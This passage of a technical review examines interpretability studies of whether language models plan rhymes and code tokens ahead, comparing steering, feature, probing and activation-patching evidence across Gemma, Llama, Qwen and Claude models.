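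Researchers also have to repeat the control for each model. Hanna and Ameisen found that forcing "is" on the 14- and 32-billion-parameter Qwen-3 models tended to make them answer "1" even where that was wrong, so the verb alone can change the number in those models. The smaller models kept the correct number even when it didn't match the verb, as in "there are 1 dog".

### Planned tokens in code

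In *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models*, Nainani, Watts and colleagues (2025) looked for planning in Gemma-2 2B on short Python exercises it could solve. They used sparse autoencoders to extract features from the outputs of the MLP layers, and counted a feature as evidence of planning if it met two conditions. First, a later token had to be among the ten or so tokens the feature promotes most. Second, subtracting the feature had to change the next token, change at least one token in between, and remove the later token from the output. They tested features in groups rather than individually, subtracting all the features that promote the same token, about 50 on average.

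In one exercise, the model has to write a function that sorts pairs by their second element. It writes "sorted(marks" and then a comma, which leads to "key=lambda x: x[1]". While it predicts the comma, features that promote "1" are already active. When the researchers suppressed these features, the model closed the bracket instead of writing the comma, so the function no longer sorted by the second element.

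The first condition means that the unit is always a particular token, because a feature that represented a concept without promoting any one token would not qualify. The features may still represent something broader than a token. In another exercise, the model was going to write "digits.sort()", and the team suppressed features that promote "sort". The model then wrote a loop that finds the largest digit, although it could have sorted the digits with Python's "sorted" instead. Either the features represented the idea of sorting, or suppressing "sort" also suppressed similar tokens. The team also found features that met both conditions although only one of their ten promoted tokens was related to the task.

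Nainani and colleagues classed 13 of the 60 exercises they examined as planning, 11 as improvisation, and 36 as neither. Some cases were ambiguous because the later token already appeared in the prompt, or because the steering turned the output into nonsense. One of their main examples may also be ambiguous. In the main text, the planned token for a formula is the "2" in "n + 2", but the appendix lists the suppressed token as "1", which is in the prompt.

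The version of the model without instruction tuning solved all 11 improvisation exercises and 7 of the 13 planning exercises. On the formula, it had features for two competing tokens, the correct "2" and a minus sign that led to a wrong answer. Suppressing the features for the minus sign made the model produce the right formula.

Nainani and colleagues also gave Gemma-2 2B the carrot couplet, which it finished with "A tasty treat, a crunchy habit." No group of features met both conditions. The circuit for "habit" contained one group of features for sounds such as "et" and another for compulsion, which was active on "had to grab" and "must". Features that promote "habit" itself mattered only at the last position. On this couplet, the model apparently combined a sound with a meaning only when it had to produce the word, and the method detected no earlier plan.

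## Steering towards a rhyme family and towards a single word

Maar and colleagues use their averaging method mainly on rhyme. For example, given the first line "The house was built with sturdy, reddish brick", Gemma2 9B continues with "And stood for years, enduring every trick". When the researchers add a single vector at the end of the first line, the model tends to end the second line with "sun and rain" instead, even though the first line still ends in "brick".

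### Subtracting one average from another

The researchers make the vector as they did for noun answers, but from first lines instead of questions. One group of lines might end in words such as "sick" and the other in words such as "pain". For rhyme families A and B:

v(A→B) = 1.5 × (mean of h(ℓ, i) over lines ending in B − mean of h(ℓ, i) over lines ending in A)

They then add v to the residual stream at layer ℓ on only one token, either the last word of the first line or the newline.

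With a multiplier of 1, v would move the average line in family A exactly onto the average for family B. Maar and colleagues found that multipliers of 1.5 or 2 gave more consistent results. They suggest the extra length makes up for errors in estimating the averages.

The experiment covers ten rhyme families, including "-ight", "-air" and "-ee". For each family, Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote 105 first lines, 85 for the averages and 20 for test prompts. In some families, too many lines ended in the same word. Steering worked better when the ending words were balanced, so the researchers replaced those sets by asking a newer Claude model for 17 words in the family and then for five lines ending in each.

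They steered between 20 pairs of rhyme families in 23 open models with 1 to 32 billion parameters, from the Gemma2, Gemma3, Llama 3 and Qwen3 series. For each model and pair, they used the layer and position where steering worked best.

### Steering at the last word and at the newline

Steering at the last word of the first line worked in every model, usually in the lower layers. In most models, steered lines ended with a word from the new rhyme family about as often as unsteered lines rhymed with their own first line. The steered rate was much lower only in the two models that were weakest at rhyming, the base versions of Gemma3 1B and Llama 3.2 3B.

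Steering at the newline had a pronounced effect only in the middle layers of Gemma2 9B and Gemma3 27B, where the effect was slightly weaker than that of steering at the last word. Maar and colleagues think some information about the original rhyme bypasses the newline, because later positions can still attend directly to the last word.

Ma and Rui repeated the experiment on three large models with ten rhyme families of their own, 100 lines per average and the same multiplier. In Gemma-3-27B, steering at the last word stopped working around layer 30. At about the same layer, steering at the newline began to work, and between layers 30 and 40 it produced the new rhyme in 85 to 95 per cent of lines. In Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.1-70B, steering at the last word worked at every layer they tried, and steering at the newline had no measurable effect. Size alone doesn't explain which models use the newline,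 since Llama is more than twice as large as Gemma.

### Whether the second line leads to the rhyme

Maar and colleagues use a regeneration test to check whether the earlier words in a line set up its rhyme. They remove the first line, delete the last word of the second, and have the model supply that word again. Given only "And stood for years, enduring every", the model no longer has "brick" to rhyme with. If it still writes "-ick" words unusually often, the remaining words must make them more likely.

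Some rhyme families are common in any text, so the researchers estimated the chance rate from how often the new word belonged to the other families. Every model scored above chance on its own unsteered lines.

That result can be explained without planning. First lines that end in "-ight" words are often about darkness or brightness. A second line on the same subject will tend to lead to "night" or "light", even if the model did not choose its words to set up a rhyme.

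Steered couplets are a better test because their first line was written for a different rhyme family. When the researchers ran the regeneration test on steered second lines, the new family appeared nearly as often as the original family had in unsteered ones. In Gemma3 27B, the two rates were also close for each family separately. Steering therefore changed the wording of the second line so that it led to the new rhyme, which is evidence of backward planning.

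The test doesn't show how early the preparation begins. It deletes only the last word, so a model could pass even if it started preparing for the rhyme only two words from the end, just before writing "sun and". To look at earlier positions, the researchers fed unsteered couplets back into the model and compared its predictions at every token of the second line, with and without the steering vector. They counted how often the most likely next token changed and how often the KL divergence, which measures how much one probability distribution differs from another, exceeded 1.

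In one example, steering Gemma3 27B from "-ee" to "-ight" changed the most likely token after "Now", the first word of the second line, from "it" to "all", although the two distributions were still similar overall. Larger and instruction-tuned models generally showed more such changes, but the position of the first change varied much less with size. These counts show that the vector affects the middle of the line, but only the regeneration test measures whether the new words suit the new rhyme.

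### What averaging removes

To see which unit the vector carries, suppose that the residual stream at the chosen position is a sum of four parts:

h = g + s(R) + u(w) + t

Here g is common to the first lines of all couplets, s(R) represents the sound of family R, u(w) represents the word w that the model plans to write, and t covers everything else, such as the topic. Subtracting one family's average from another's removes g. The average keeps s(R) at full strength because every line in the family shares it. If the 85 lines led the model to plan 17 different words equally often, each u(w) would have a weight of only 1/17 in the average.

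The method therefore cancels most of what distinguishes one word from another. Its success shows that a direction for the whole family is enough to change the rhyme, but the model could still be planning specific words. After the vector changes the sound, later layers could use the new sound to retrieve "rain" before the second line begins, much as Claude 3.5 Haiku seems to retrieve "rabbit", and the family score would be the same.

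The cancelling may also be incomplete. Maar and colleagues balanced the words that end the first lines, but a plan concerns the words that end the second lines, which the model chooses. If a model would end the second line with "night" for 40 of the 85 "-ight" first lines, almost half of u("night") would remain in the average, and steered lines should tend to end in "night".

The published scores don't show whether there is such a lean, since any "-ight" word counts as a success. The researchers have released the steered couplets, so anyone could count how often each word ends them and compare the shares with those in unsteered "-ight" couplets. The count would be most informative for vectors made from very few lines, because averaging then cancels little of what is specific to each line, and with a single line it cancels nothing. In the most capable Gemma3 models, a handful of lines, or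 even one pair, was enough for effective steering.

### Steering between "night" and "light"

Maar and colleagues also tried to steer models towards a single word. On Manifund, a site for funding research projects, they wrote that they planned to repeat all the rhyme experiments with specific words. The paper documents one such experiment, with two models and one test prompt, and reports that similar experiments gave similar results.

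The researchers asked Claude 3.5 Sonnet for 20 couplets ending in "night" and 20 ending in "light", with first lines that strongly suggested the word. For each first line, they sampled 500 second lines from the model and kept the prompt only if at least 80 per cent ended in the intended word. This left a handful of prompts for each word. The steering vector was the difference between the two groups' average activations at the newline. They applied it to the line "The forest path seemed to shrink quite tight" and sampled 500 endings.

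Steering changed the probability of a word by at most 20 percentage points in Gemma2 9B and 50 in Gemma3 27B. With 500 samples, the sampling error on each estimate is under 5 points, so both effects are real for this prompt, but it is unknown how they would vary across prompts.

Both words rhyme with "tight", so P(w | x) again splits into P(R | x) × P(w | R, x). If steering doesn't change the share of lines ending in "-ight", the whole change in a word's probability comes from the second factor, the word's share of its rhyme family. Because P(R | x) can't exceed 1, that share must change by at least as much as the probability. If 80 per cent of lines ended in "-ight", for example, a 50-point change in the probability of "light" would mean a 62.5-point change in its share. A vector that held only the sound would not change these shares, so the newline in Gemma3 27B must contain something more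 specific than the rhyme.

The vector might represent a topic rather than a word. The researchers kept only first lines that almost always led to one ending, and those are the lines whose subject most clearly suggests night or light. The two averages therefore differ in topic about as much as they could. Adding the vector might make the forest path darker or brighter, and the model could then choose a rhyme that suits the scene when it reaches the end of the line.

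Adding the same vector after a first line that ends in "door" would test this. If the vector represents the word "night", some second lines should end in "night" and break the rhyme, as happened when Lindsey and colleagues injected "green" into Haiku. If it represents a topic, the second lines should become darker but still end in words such as "floor".

The experiment could also understate word planning. "Night" and "light" rhyme, so the vector between them lacks the difference in sound, which is the largest difference between two rhyme families. At the same multiplier, it probably changes the model's activations less than a vector between families does. Averages over a handful of lines are also noisy, and steering can't make a word much more frequent if it already ends many of the lines. It is hard to say which of these biases is larger.

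Maar and colleagues suggest that planning for specific words may emerge as models get larger, and that word steering might work better in larger models such as Haiku. The larger of the two Gemma models did respond more strongly, but the two also differ in generation and training, so the comparison is weak evidence for an effect of size.

### Features for "-ight" and "-eep"

To find out whether the model itself has a unit for a rhyme family, which an average can't show, Maar and colleagues used Gemma Scope, a public collection of sparse autoencoders for Gemma models. In a dictionary of about 16,000 features for layer 20 of Gemma2 9B, they found one feature that tends to activate on words rhyming with "night" and another that tends to activate on words rhyming with "deep".

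They subtracted the decoder vector of the "-eep" feature from that of the "-ight" feature, multiplied the result by 100, and added it at the newline after a first line ending in "softly weep". In 832 of 1,000 samples, the second line ended in an "-ight" word. The five sample lines they print end in "night", "bright", "night", "light" and "might", so the same vector allowed several different words.

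This result comes from a single prompt, and the researchers had to tune the multiplier. The dictionary is also small, so finding a rhyme-family feature in it is weak evidence that the model does not represent planned words.

In couplets that rhyme on "-ight", the "-ight" feature activates on the last word of the first line and on the newline after it, but not on the newline after the second line. This pattern appeared across a sample of 100 couplets.

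Both lines of such a couplet end in an "-ight" word, but the feature is active only after the first line, where another rhyme is due. If the newline just recorded the sound of the preceding word, the feature should be active after both lines. Gemma2 9B therefore seems to copy the sound to the newline for use in the next line. This evidence doesn't depend on steering, though it concerns one feature in one model.

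Llama 3.1 8B also has a feature for words that rhyme with "night", but the feature is no more active on the newline after such a word than on words from another rhyme family. Steering at the newline doesn't work in Llama either.

The researchers also steered using the difference between a linear probe's weights for two rhyme families. After the line about the brick house, they steered Gemma2 9B from "-ick" towards "-ore". The four steered lines they print end in "core", "core", "yore" and "lore". One reads "And stood for years, a testament to yore", where an unsteered line had "And stood for years, a testament to stick". Only the last word differs, so at least some successful steering involves no backward planning.

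### Rhyme sounds and shared tokens

Words that rhyme may also share a final token. If every word in a rhyme family did, the steering vector could just be swapping one final token for another, with no representation of sound involved.

Of the rhyming words in the data, 72 per cent are single tokens in Gemma2, 67 per cent in Gemma3, and 51 per cent in Llama 3 and Qwen3. Rhyming words that a model splits often end in different tokens. Gemma2 divides "flair" into "fla" and "ir", "glare" into "g" and "lare", and "despair" into "des" and "pair". When Maar and colleagues recalculated their results using only test lines whose last word is one token in every model, the rhyming, steering and regeneration rates hardly changed.

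These checks make shared tokens an unlikely explanation, but they don't fully separate sound from spelling, because a model can learn how a single-token word is spelled. Families such as "-air" help separate the two, since "rare" rhymes with "flair" and "despair" but is spelled differently. Averaging only over words spelled "-air", and then counting endings spelled "-are", would directly test whether the steering depends on sound or spelling.

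### Two attention heads in Gemma2 9B

Maar and colleagues studied how the altered newline affects the middle of the line, using four couplets in Gemma2 9B at points where steering changed the next word. For example, after "And stood for years, enduring", "every" is more likely without steering and leads to "trick", while "sun" is more likely with steering and leads to "rain".

The researchers then ran the model without the steering vector and changed only the two attention heads that read the last word and the newline. At the latest token, they replaced these heads' outputs with the ones from the steered run. The table compares the logits (the model's raw scores for each token) of the steered and unsteered continuations. A positive number means the steered continuation has the higher logit.

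| First words of the two continuations | No steering | Two heads replaced | Full steering | Share of the effect recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "every" or "sun" | −2.60 | 4.61 | 5.48 | 89% |
| "in" or "quite" | −3.37 | 1.47 | 4.77 | 59% |
| "where" or "bathed" | −14.50 | 2.06 | 3.39 | 93% |
| "day" or "ages" | −4.94 | −1.07 | 0.93 | 66% |

In three of the four couplets, the two heads were enough to reverse the model's choice of an intermediate word. In the fourth, they shifted the choice most of the way towards a reversal. Replacing the outputs of MLP layers 30 to 39, which process what the heads have copied, reproduced almost all of the effect of steering.

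This shows that the representation at the newline affects the words that prepare the rhyme, but not whether it encodes a specific word or only a sound. A plan for the sound alone could also produce "sun and", since an "-ain" rhyme follows it easily. The researchers also chose points where steering had a large effect, so the four couplets can't show how often the model works this way.

Gemma3 27B can get the rhyme from either the last word or the newline. In tests that blocked attention to one or both of them, the model rhymed poorly only when both were blocked. Its regeneration scores were highest when both were available.

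### Whether steering only changes what the model has read

A sceptic could say that adding an "-ain" vector to the word "brick" alters the model's record of the first line rather than a plan. The model would then continue as if it had read some "-ain" word, and the rhyme would change even if the model looked back at the altered word only when it had to choose a rhyme.

This account works well if it only has to explain the final rhyme. In most of the 23 models, only the last word of the first line responds strongly to steering.

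A late look-up doesn't explain the regeneration results, however, because it would not change the earlier words. If the model uses the altered sound to choose "sun and" before it writes "rain", it is preparing for the rhyme, whether the sound is represented at the newline or at a word it has read.

A vector averaged over 17 words and 85 lines has no single subject, so it shouldn't push the second line towards one. With a vector for one word, such as "rain", the model could write about the weather as if it had read that word, and then reach "rain" without any planning. Averaging is less likely to remove the shared subject from a family that includes "night", "light" and "bright", since these words are related in meaning as well as sound.

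In Gemma2 9B and Gemma3 27B, steering also works at the newline, where it doesn't change the representation of "brick". The newline could still hold a second copy of the record. But in Gemma2 9B, the "-ight" feature is inactive after a completed couplet, which suggests that the model makes this copy only when it has a rhyme to write.

### Why the Qwen-3 test found less backward planning

Maar and colleagues report backward planning in every model they tested, but Hanna and Ameisen found little of it in the Qwen-3 models in their couplet study. Both studies included the 8- and 14-billion-parameter Qwen-3 models, so the choice of models doesn't explain the disagreement, but their tests measure different things.

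| | Maar and colleagues | Hanna and Ameisen |
|---|---|---|
| First line while the model supplies the last word | Removed | Present |
| Steering at that stage | Off | On in the main comparison |
| Comparison for the new rhyme | Rate in unsteered couplets | The original wording, also with steering on |
| What the researchers added | The whole difference between two averages | Selected vowel and consonant features |

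When the first line is removed, only the wording of the second line can favour a rhyme, so even a slight effect is detectable. In Hanna and Ameisen's test, steering introduces the new rhyme, which can hide the wording's effect.

In an invented example, the steered wording alone leads to the new rhyme family 15 per cent of the time and the original wording 5 per cent, so the regeneration test would find a threefold difference. If steering determines the rhyme in 40 per cent of lines whatever the wording, and the wording determines the rest, the rates become 49 and 43 per cent, which is a small gap to detect. If the first line's original sound determines the rest instead of the wording, there is no gap.

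The interventions also differ. Hanna and Ameisen's rule for finding sound features misses a fair number of them, so their steering may have changed only part of what the model uses to plan a line. An average difference, by contrast, includes whatever distinguishes the two groups of lines, whether or not a transcoder has a feature for it.

The studies also use different standards for backward planning. Maar and colleagues report it as successful if a model scores above chance, while Hanna and Ameisen ask whether the planning is strong. Hanna and Ameisen's two largest models did lean slightly in the expected direction. The Qwen-3 models may well prepare a little for the rhyme, perhaps only in the last few words. Running the regeneration test on Hanna and Ameisen's steered lines would show how much of the disagreement comes from the scoring.

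### Comparing models by the size of the vector

Jacopin objects to using one multiplier for all models. In his partial replication, the difference between averages had a length of 4.0 in Llama 3.2 1B, 11.5 in Llama 3.2 3B and 116.1 in Gemma 2 2B. A multiplier of 1.5 therefore adds a vector about 29 times as long to Gemma 2 2B as to Llama 3.2 1B, though Jacopin describes the variation as tenfold.

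Steering also had opposite effects on two of the models, lowering the rhyme rate of Llama 3.2 3B from 60 to 30 per cent but raising that of Gemma 2 2B by 20 percentage points at a multiplier of 1. Matching the lengths of the added vectors didn't remove the difference. He concludes that the method shifts rhyming at the level of the rhyme family but doesn't control the specific word, and that comparisons between models are unreliable.

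The raw lengths weaken the comparison less than they seem to, because the typical length of residual-stream vectors differs between models. A vector of length 116 may be a large change in one model and a modest one in another. In every model, a multiplier of 1 moves the average for one family onto the average for the other. Matching absolute lengths, as Jacopin did, loses this common scale. Dividing each vector's length by the typical length of the residual stream at the same layer would make a fairer comparison.

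His replication also differs from the published experiment in its choice of layer. He steered every model at a layer four-fifths of the way up, while Maar and colleagues chose the best layer for each model and pair, usually a low one for the last word. The fall in Llama's rhyme rate came from six lines, which implies a sample of about 20. A lower rhyme rate is hard to interpret without a count of lines that ended in the target rhyme family, because a line successfully steered to a new rhyme no longer rhymes with its first line.

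The criticism weakens rankings of models by how well they respond to steering, and therefore the claim that larger models plan more. It hardly affects comparisons within one model, such as between steering at the last word and at the newline, or between one rhyme family and another.

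## Probing and patching the end of the first line

Linear probes and activation patching work on the vectors from individual prompts, so they preserve the detail that distinguishes one planned word from another. Averaging vectors over dozens of first lines keeps what the lines share but loses most of this detail. A probe tests what information a vector contains, and patching tests whether the model uses that information.

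A linear probe gives every possible label j a score:

score(j) = w_j · h + b_j

Researchers fit the weights w_j and b_j on vectors whose labels they already know, leaving the language model unchanged. If the probe then labels new vectors correctly, the vectors contain the information in a form that a weighted sum can extract, although the model may never extract it. Researchers also set the unit in advance when they choose the labels, because a probe trained on word labels will output a word whatever the vector represents.

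### Phonemes in Llama's token embeddings

Before asking whether a model plans a sound, it helps to know whether a model trained only on text represents sound at all. McLaughlin, Khurana and Merullo (2025), in *I Have No Mouth, and I Must Rhyme*, tested this on Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct. They trained a probe on the model's token embeddings to predict which of 44 English phonemes (distinct speech sounds) each word contains. The probe was right for about 96 per cent of single-token words, compared with 42 per cent for the same kind of probe trained on random vectors.

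Random vectors contain no information about sound, so 42 per cent is surprisingly high. The probe probably memorised many words, since 2,048 numbers per word are enough for a linear probe to fit arbitrary labels for a few thousand words. McLaughlin and colleagues don't describe a separate set of test words. The 54-point gap still suggests that the embeddings contain information about sound, but the probe might score well below 96 per cent on words it had never seen.

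The probe has one set of weights for each phoneme, which also defines a direction in the embedding space. To test whether the model uses these directions, the researchers asked it for words that rhyme with a given word and changed that word's embedding e:

e′ = e + c × (μ − ξ)

Here ξ is the direction for the word's own vowel, μ is the direction for another vowel, and c sets the strength. For "leet", raising c moved the model's answers from words with the same vowel to words with the vowel of "let". But the directions are not perfectly separate. A weak push from the vowel of "store" towards that of "let" produced words with the vowel of "leet".

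The researchers then looked for the parts of the model that carry the sound to the answer. A "phoneme mover head" in layer 12 had the largest effect, accounting for 48% of the difference between two rhyming answers, compared with 19% for the next component. This attention head attends to the word that needs a rhyme and promotes tokens that sound like it. In 100 prompts that the researchers checked by hand, the model found a rhyme only when at least half of the ten tokens the head promoted most had similar sounds. Even then, it failed in 25 of 80 cases, so carrying the sound isn't enough to produce a rhyme.

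When the researchers disabled this head and two others with similar attention patterns, the model stopped giving single-token rhymes. Instead it built words from pieces, which did not always rhyme. For "plush", it might write "l" and then "ush". The model behaved normally if any one of the three heads was left in place.

None of these experiments separates sound from spelling. "Leet" and "let" differ in letters as well as vowel sounds, and "ush" is both a sound and a string of letters. Two findings favour sound. First, the head also promotes tokens in other scripts, such as an Arabic token pronounced "sh" for "plush" and a Hindi one pronounced "een" for "clean". These share no letters with the English words, though a model could learn such matches from names written in both scripts. Second, the phoneme directions are partly ordered by phonetics. Voiced consonants differ from their voiceless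 partners in a consistent way, and most vowels line up roughly by tongue position. English spelling shows neither pattern.

A stronger test of the probe would use irregularly spelled words such as "height" and "weight", as Kim and Lee did for the first sounds of words.

The prompt in this study asks for a rhyme immediately, so the model has nothing to plan. The results show that a small model has usable information about the sound of a word it has read, which it would need to plan a rhyme.

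### Decoding tokens the model has not yet written

Research on reading future tokens from activations predates the couplet studies. In 2023, Pal and colleagues introduced FutureLens, which tests whether one hidden state can be used to predict the token after next as well as the next one. Kim and Lee later adapted it to find the noun after an article. Ma and Rui credit *Emergent Response Planning in LLMs* (Dong and colleagues, 2025), among other studies, with finding information in some models that would be compatible with planning.

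Ma and Rui first measured how far ahead a probe can predict in ordinary text. They took 1,200 passages from The Pile, a large text collection, and had each model continue them. They then trained probes to predict, from a single vector, the token k places ahead. Accuracy fell steadily as k grew, and at eight tokens the probes did no better than a baseline that used only the overall frequency of each token.

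For the main experiment, Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote 1,200 rhyming couplets on varied topics. The researchers removed the second lines and had each model write its own, always choosing the most likely token. They trained the probes on 1,000 couplets and tested them on the other 200. Each probe used the vector at one layer and position to predict the rhyme word the model wrote at the end of the second line.

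In the largest Qwen3, Gemma-3 and Llama-3 models, the couplet probes at the newline did far better than the probes for ordinary text did at a distance of eight tokens, the average distance between the newline and the second rhyme word. This was even though the couplet probes probably had much less training data, since each couplet supplies only one example and each passage from The Pile supplies many.

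Probes at the newline and at the last word of the first line also outperform probes at the first few tokens of the second line, even though those tokens are closer to the rhyme. The information is therefore concentrated at the end of the first line. Later positions may not need their own copy, because attention heads can retrieve the information when needed.

### Exact words and rhyming words

Ma and Rui scored the probes in two ways. The top-5 score counts a prediction as correct if the exact second rhyme word is among the probe's five most likely tokens. The rhyme score also accepts other words that rhyme, according to the CMU Pronouncing Dictionary. They plotted both scores by layer and described the same broad pattern for each.

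A large gap between these scores might seem to show that the newline holds a sound and not a word. But a probe can get a good top-5 score from the sound alone. Suppose that after first lines ending in "fright", a model's second lines end in these words (the figures are invented):

| Ending | Share of second lines |
|---|---|
| night | 40% |
| light | 25% |
| sight | 12% |
| bright | 8% |
| flight | 5% |
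| other rhymes | 10% |

A probe with access only to the sound would score best by always naming the five most common endings with that sound. Its top-5 score would be 90 per cent and its rhyme score 100 per cent, even though the vector held no information about which of these words was coming. With a single guess it would be right 40 per cent of the time, so a top-1 score is more informative. Ma and Rui report that their top-1 curves look like the top-5 curves scaled down, which would be consistent with the vector encoding either a word or a sound.

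The small training set has the opposite effect. The researchers fitted the probe on 1,000 couplets, but for Gemma-3-27B, a probe over the whole vocabulary has about 1.4 billion weights. It has almost no chance of predicting a word that never ended a training couplet, even if the newline represents that word clearly. It could still predict a more common word that rhymes with it, so rare endings would lower the exact score more than the rhyme score.

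### What the first rhyme word already predicts

The more serious problem is that the first rhyme word is a good predictor of the second. If a model often rhymes "fright" with "night", "night" can be predicted from "fright" without examining the model's activations. A newline probe might only be making this same prediction, because attention heads copy information about the line's last word to the newline.

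Neither the probes for ordinary text nor the frequency baseline controls for this. Ordinary text doesn't require a word eight tokens later to rhyme with the current one, and the baseline ignores the first line. The missing control is a predictor that sees only the first rhyme word and lists the endings that most often follow words with that sound in the training couplets. If a newline probe predicted exact words better than this control, the newline would have to contain information beyond the first rhyme word, although that information might be the topic.

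Ma and Rui ran something close to this control. In the lowest layers, the vector at the last word contains little except the word itself, so a probe there predicts the second rhyme word mostly from the first. These probes are the most accurate at that position, which suggests that the first rhyme word provides much of the accuracy. Comparing them with the best newline probes would be informative but not decisive, because the newline might hold the rhyme sound in a form that is easier to learn from 1,000 examples. A probe there could then be more accurate even if the newline held no planned word.

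### Why the probe signal grows with size

To compare models, Ma and Rui take the accuracy of the newline probe minus that of the probe at the first token of the second line, and use the largest gap at any layer. In Gemma-3, the gap grows from 0.11 at 1 billion parameters to 0.38 at 27 billion. In Qwen3 and Llama-3 models with up to 8 billion parameters, the gap isn't clearly different from zero, but in the largest model of each family it is. Ma and Rui interpret this as a sign that larger models develop representations compatible with planning.

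Better rhyming could produce the same trend. Weak models often fail to rhyme, so the last words of their second lines are harder to predict from any information at the newline. As models get better at rhyming, the first rhyme word predicts the second better, so a probe that uses only the first word's sound would also become more accurate. Comparing only couplets that every model rhymed would reduce this effect.

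The gap also depends on both positions, so a small model could have plenty of rhyme information at the newline and still have a gap of zero if there is as much at the next token.

### Replacing one vector with another

Activation patching tests use directly. One of Ma and Rui's prompts has a first line ending in "She felt a sudden sense of fright", and its partner has "fear" instead. They run the model on the "fear" prompt and save its vectors. They then run it on the "fright" prompt and overwrite the vector at one layer and position with the saved one:

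h(ℓ, i) ← h′(ℓ, i)

The layers above then compute from the new vector. If the second line now rhymes with "fear", the replaced vector contained information that the model uses to choose a rhyme. In one successful case, the model wrote "and hoped that someone would appear".

The experiment uses five pairs of prompts and samples 20 second lines for each pair at every layer and position. The other four pairs end in "doom" and "dread", "bliss" and "joy", "dark" and "night", and "grief" and "pain". The words in each pair have similar meanings but different sounds, so a change of rhyme is unlikely to come from a change of topic.

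In Gemma-3-27B, patching the last word works well in the lower layers, but its effect drops sharply at around layer 30. Patching the newline begins to work at about the same depth and is most effective at layer 33, where 63% of second lines take the new rhyme (95% interval 48–78%). Rates for individual pairs range from 40% to 90%. With only five pairs, the location of the switch is much better established than the size of the effect.

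Ma and Rui call this switch a handoff. Below layer 30, replacing the newline's vector changes little because the newline does not yet carry the information about the rhyme. By layer 33 it does, and later positions read the information mainly from there, so changing the last word's vector at that depth has little effect. They found the switch at about the same depth in their steering experiment.

They also replaced the vectors at every layer at once. For some of the 14 models, the table gives the percentage of second lines that used the new rhyme.

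| Model | Last word replaced | Newline replaced |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 0.6B | 1 | 7 |
| Qwen3 14B | 63 | 7 |
| Qwen3 32B | 76 | 1 |
| Gemma-3 4B | 78 | 0 |
| Gemma-3 12B | 90 | 0 |
| Gemma-3 27B | 85 | 67 |
| Llama-3 8B | 79 | 2 |
| Llama-3 70B | 75 | 2 |

Only Gemma-3-27B makes substantial use of the newline. The 7 per cent figures for two Qwen3 models probably reflect accidental rhymes, because the smallest model takes the new rhyme less often when the last word itself is replaced. Even in Gemma-3-27B, replacing the newline leaves the last word in place as a second source for the rhyme.

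The other two Gemma-3 models in the table show most clearly that a probe can find information the model doesn't use. Both have a positive probe gap at the newline, yet replacing the newline never produced the new rhyme in either.

To check that disruption alone didn't cause the new rhyme, the researchers replaced the last word's vector with zeros or with a vector from a sentence about the weather. In Qwen3-32B and Gemma-3-27B, these replacements almost never produced the new rhyme.

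### Five heads that carry the rhyme to the newline

Ma and Rui next asked how the information reaches the newline in Gemma-3-27B. They ranked the attention heads in layers 27 to 45 by how much weight each puts on the last word from the newline position. Three heads in layers 28 and 30 put at least 95 per cent of their weight on that word.

Replacing the outputs of one, two or three of the top heads at the newline had almost no effect. Replacing five produced the new rhyme in 46 per cent of lines. With fewer heads replaced, the others probably still supplied enough information about the original rhyme for the model to keep using it.

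A stricter test isolates the route from the last word through these heads. The researchers ran the original prompt with only the last word's vector replaced and saved each head's output at the newline. They then reran the original prompt, changing only the outputs of selected heads to the saved ones. Inserting the outputs of the same five heads produced the new rhyme in 57 per cent of lines, about 90 per cent of the effect of replacing the whole vector at layer 33. Neither random sets of heads nor heads chosen for attending to the comma had any effect. Both rates come from five pairs of prompts, so the true share could be well below 90 per cent or as high as 100 per cent.

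The heads carry information from the first rhyme word, and the simplest explanation is that they carry its sound. But the model could already have chosen candidates for the second rhyme word by layer 28, while processing the last word, and the heads would then carry those too. Researchers could test this by decoding the heads' outputs into tokens, as McLaughlin and colleagues did for the phoneme mover head. If the decoded list after "fear" contained many rhymes, such as "near", "clear" and "appear", that would suggest the heads carry a sound, whereas one clear favourite would suggest they carry a specific word.

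In Claude 3.5 Haiku, the planned-word features that Lindsey and colleagues found write to the MLP outputs at the newline. Replacing the outputs of MLP layers at that position in Gemma-3-27B never produced the new rhyme, but this is weak evidence that Gemma doesn't form a planned word there. The attention heads were still supplying the original rhyme and could have overridden the replaced outputs. MLP layers could also turn the sound into a word after the heads deliver it, and the test on the five heads would have included that effect.

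### A patch within one rhyme family

Patching the whole vector shows where the model stores information that it uses, but not whether the unit is a sound or a word. The vector from the "fear" prompt changes the sound and any planned word together, and any word that rhymes with "fear" counts as a success.

Counting how often the patched lines end in "appear" wouldn't do much to show whether the newline holds that word or only its sound, because both accounts predict about the same result with these prompts. If the newline holds "appear", the patched lines should end in "appear" about as often as unpatched lines on the "fear" prompt do. If it holds only the sound, the model has to use the rest of the prompt to choose the word. Because the prompts use near-synonyms to control for topic, the rest of the prompt is almost the same in both runs, including the opening words of the second line, so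 the model should still choose "appear" about as often.

Patching between two prompts with the same sound, as in the example of the carrot and the wine, would test whether the newline holds the sound or the word. Both first lines could end in "sight" and describe a lamp to keep the topic constant too. They would be worded so that the model nearly always ends one couplet with "light" and the other with "bright". The experimenter would find such lines by sampling many second lines for each, as Maar and colleagues did for "night" and "light", and then move the newline's vector from the "light" prompt to the "bright" prompt. If the newline holds only the sound, the second line should still end in "bright". If it holds the word, "light" should become much more common. Small differences between the scenes could still affect the result.

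Repeating this at each layer would show when a word appears. In Gemma-3-27B, the patch might have no effect at layer 31 but change the word at layer 40. That would mean the heads carried a sound to the newline and the model then used it to choose a word there, the same order that Lindsey and colleagues found in Haiku. The experiment would need more than the current five pairs. About 20 would halve the width of the interval, if they varied as much as those five.

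### Swapping "fight" for "light"

Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, made a change within one rhyme family in Claude Sonnet 4.5. Their method, the Jacobian lens, gives each token in the vocabulary its own direction at each layer. To find these directions, they measure how a small change to a vector at layer ℓ and position t affects the final layer at that position and every later one, and average over 1,000 passages of text:

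J(ℓ) = average of ∂h(final, t′) / ∂h(ℓ, t), over all t′ ≥ t

Multiplying a vector by J(ℓ) and applying the model's usual last step ranks tokens by how strongly the vector tends to make the model write them, now or later. Because the average in J(ℓ) includes later positions, a planned word can rank high long before the model writes it.

The method used to read a vector can determine whether a plan is visible. When applied at the newline in a set of poems, the Jacobian lens recovered the planned word much more often than the logit lens, which applies the model's last step directly to the intermediate vector. The tuned lens, trained to match the model's next-token prediction, recovered almost nothing. Its output at a line break tends to be the whitespace that comes next.

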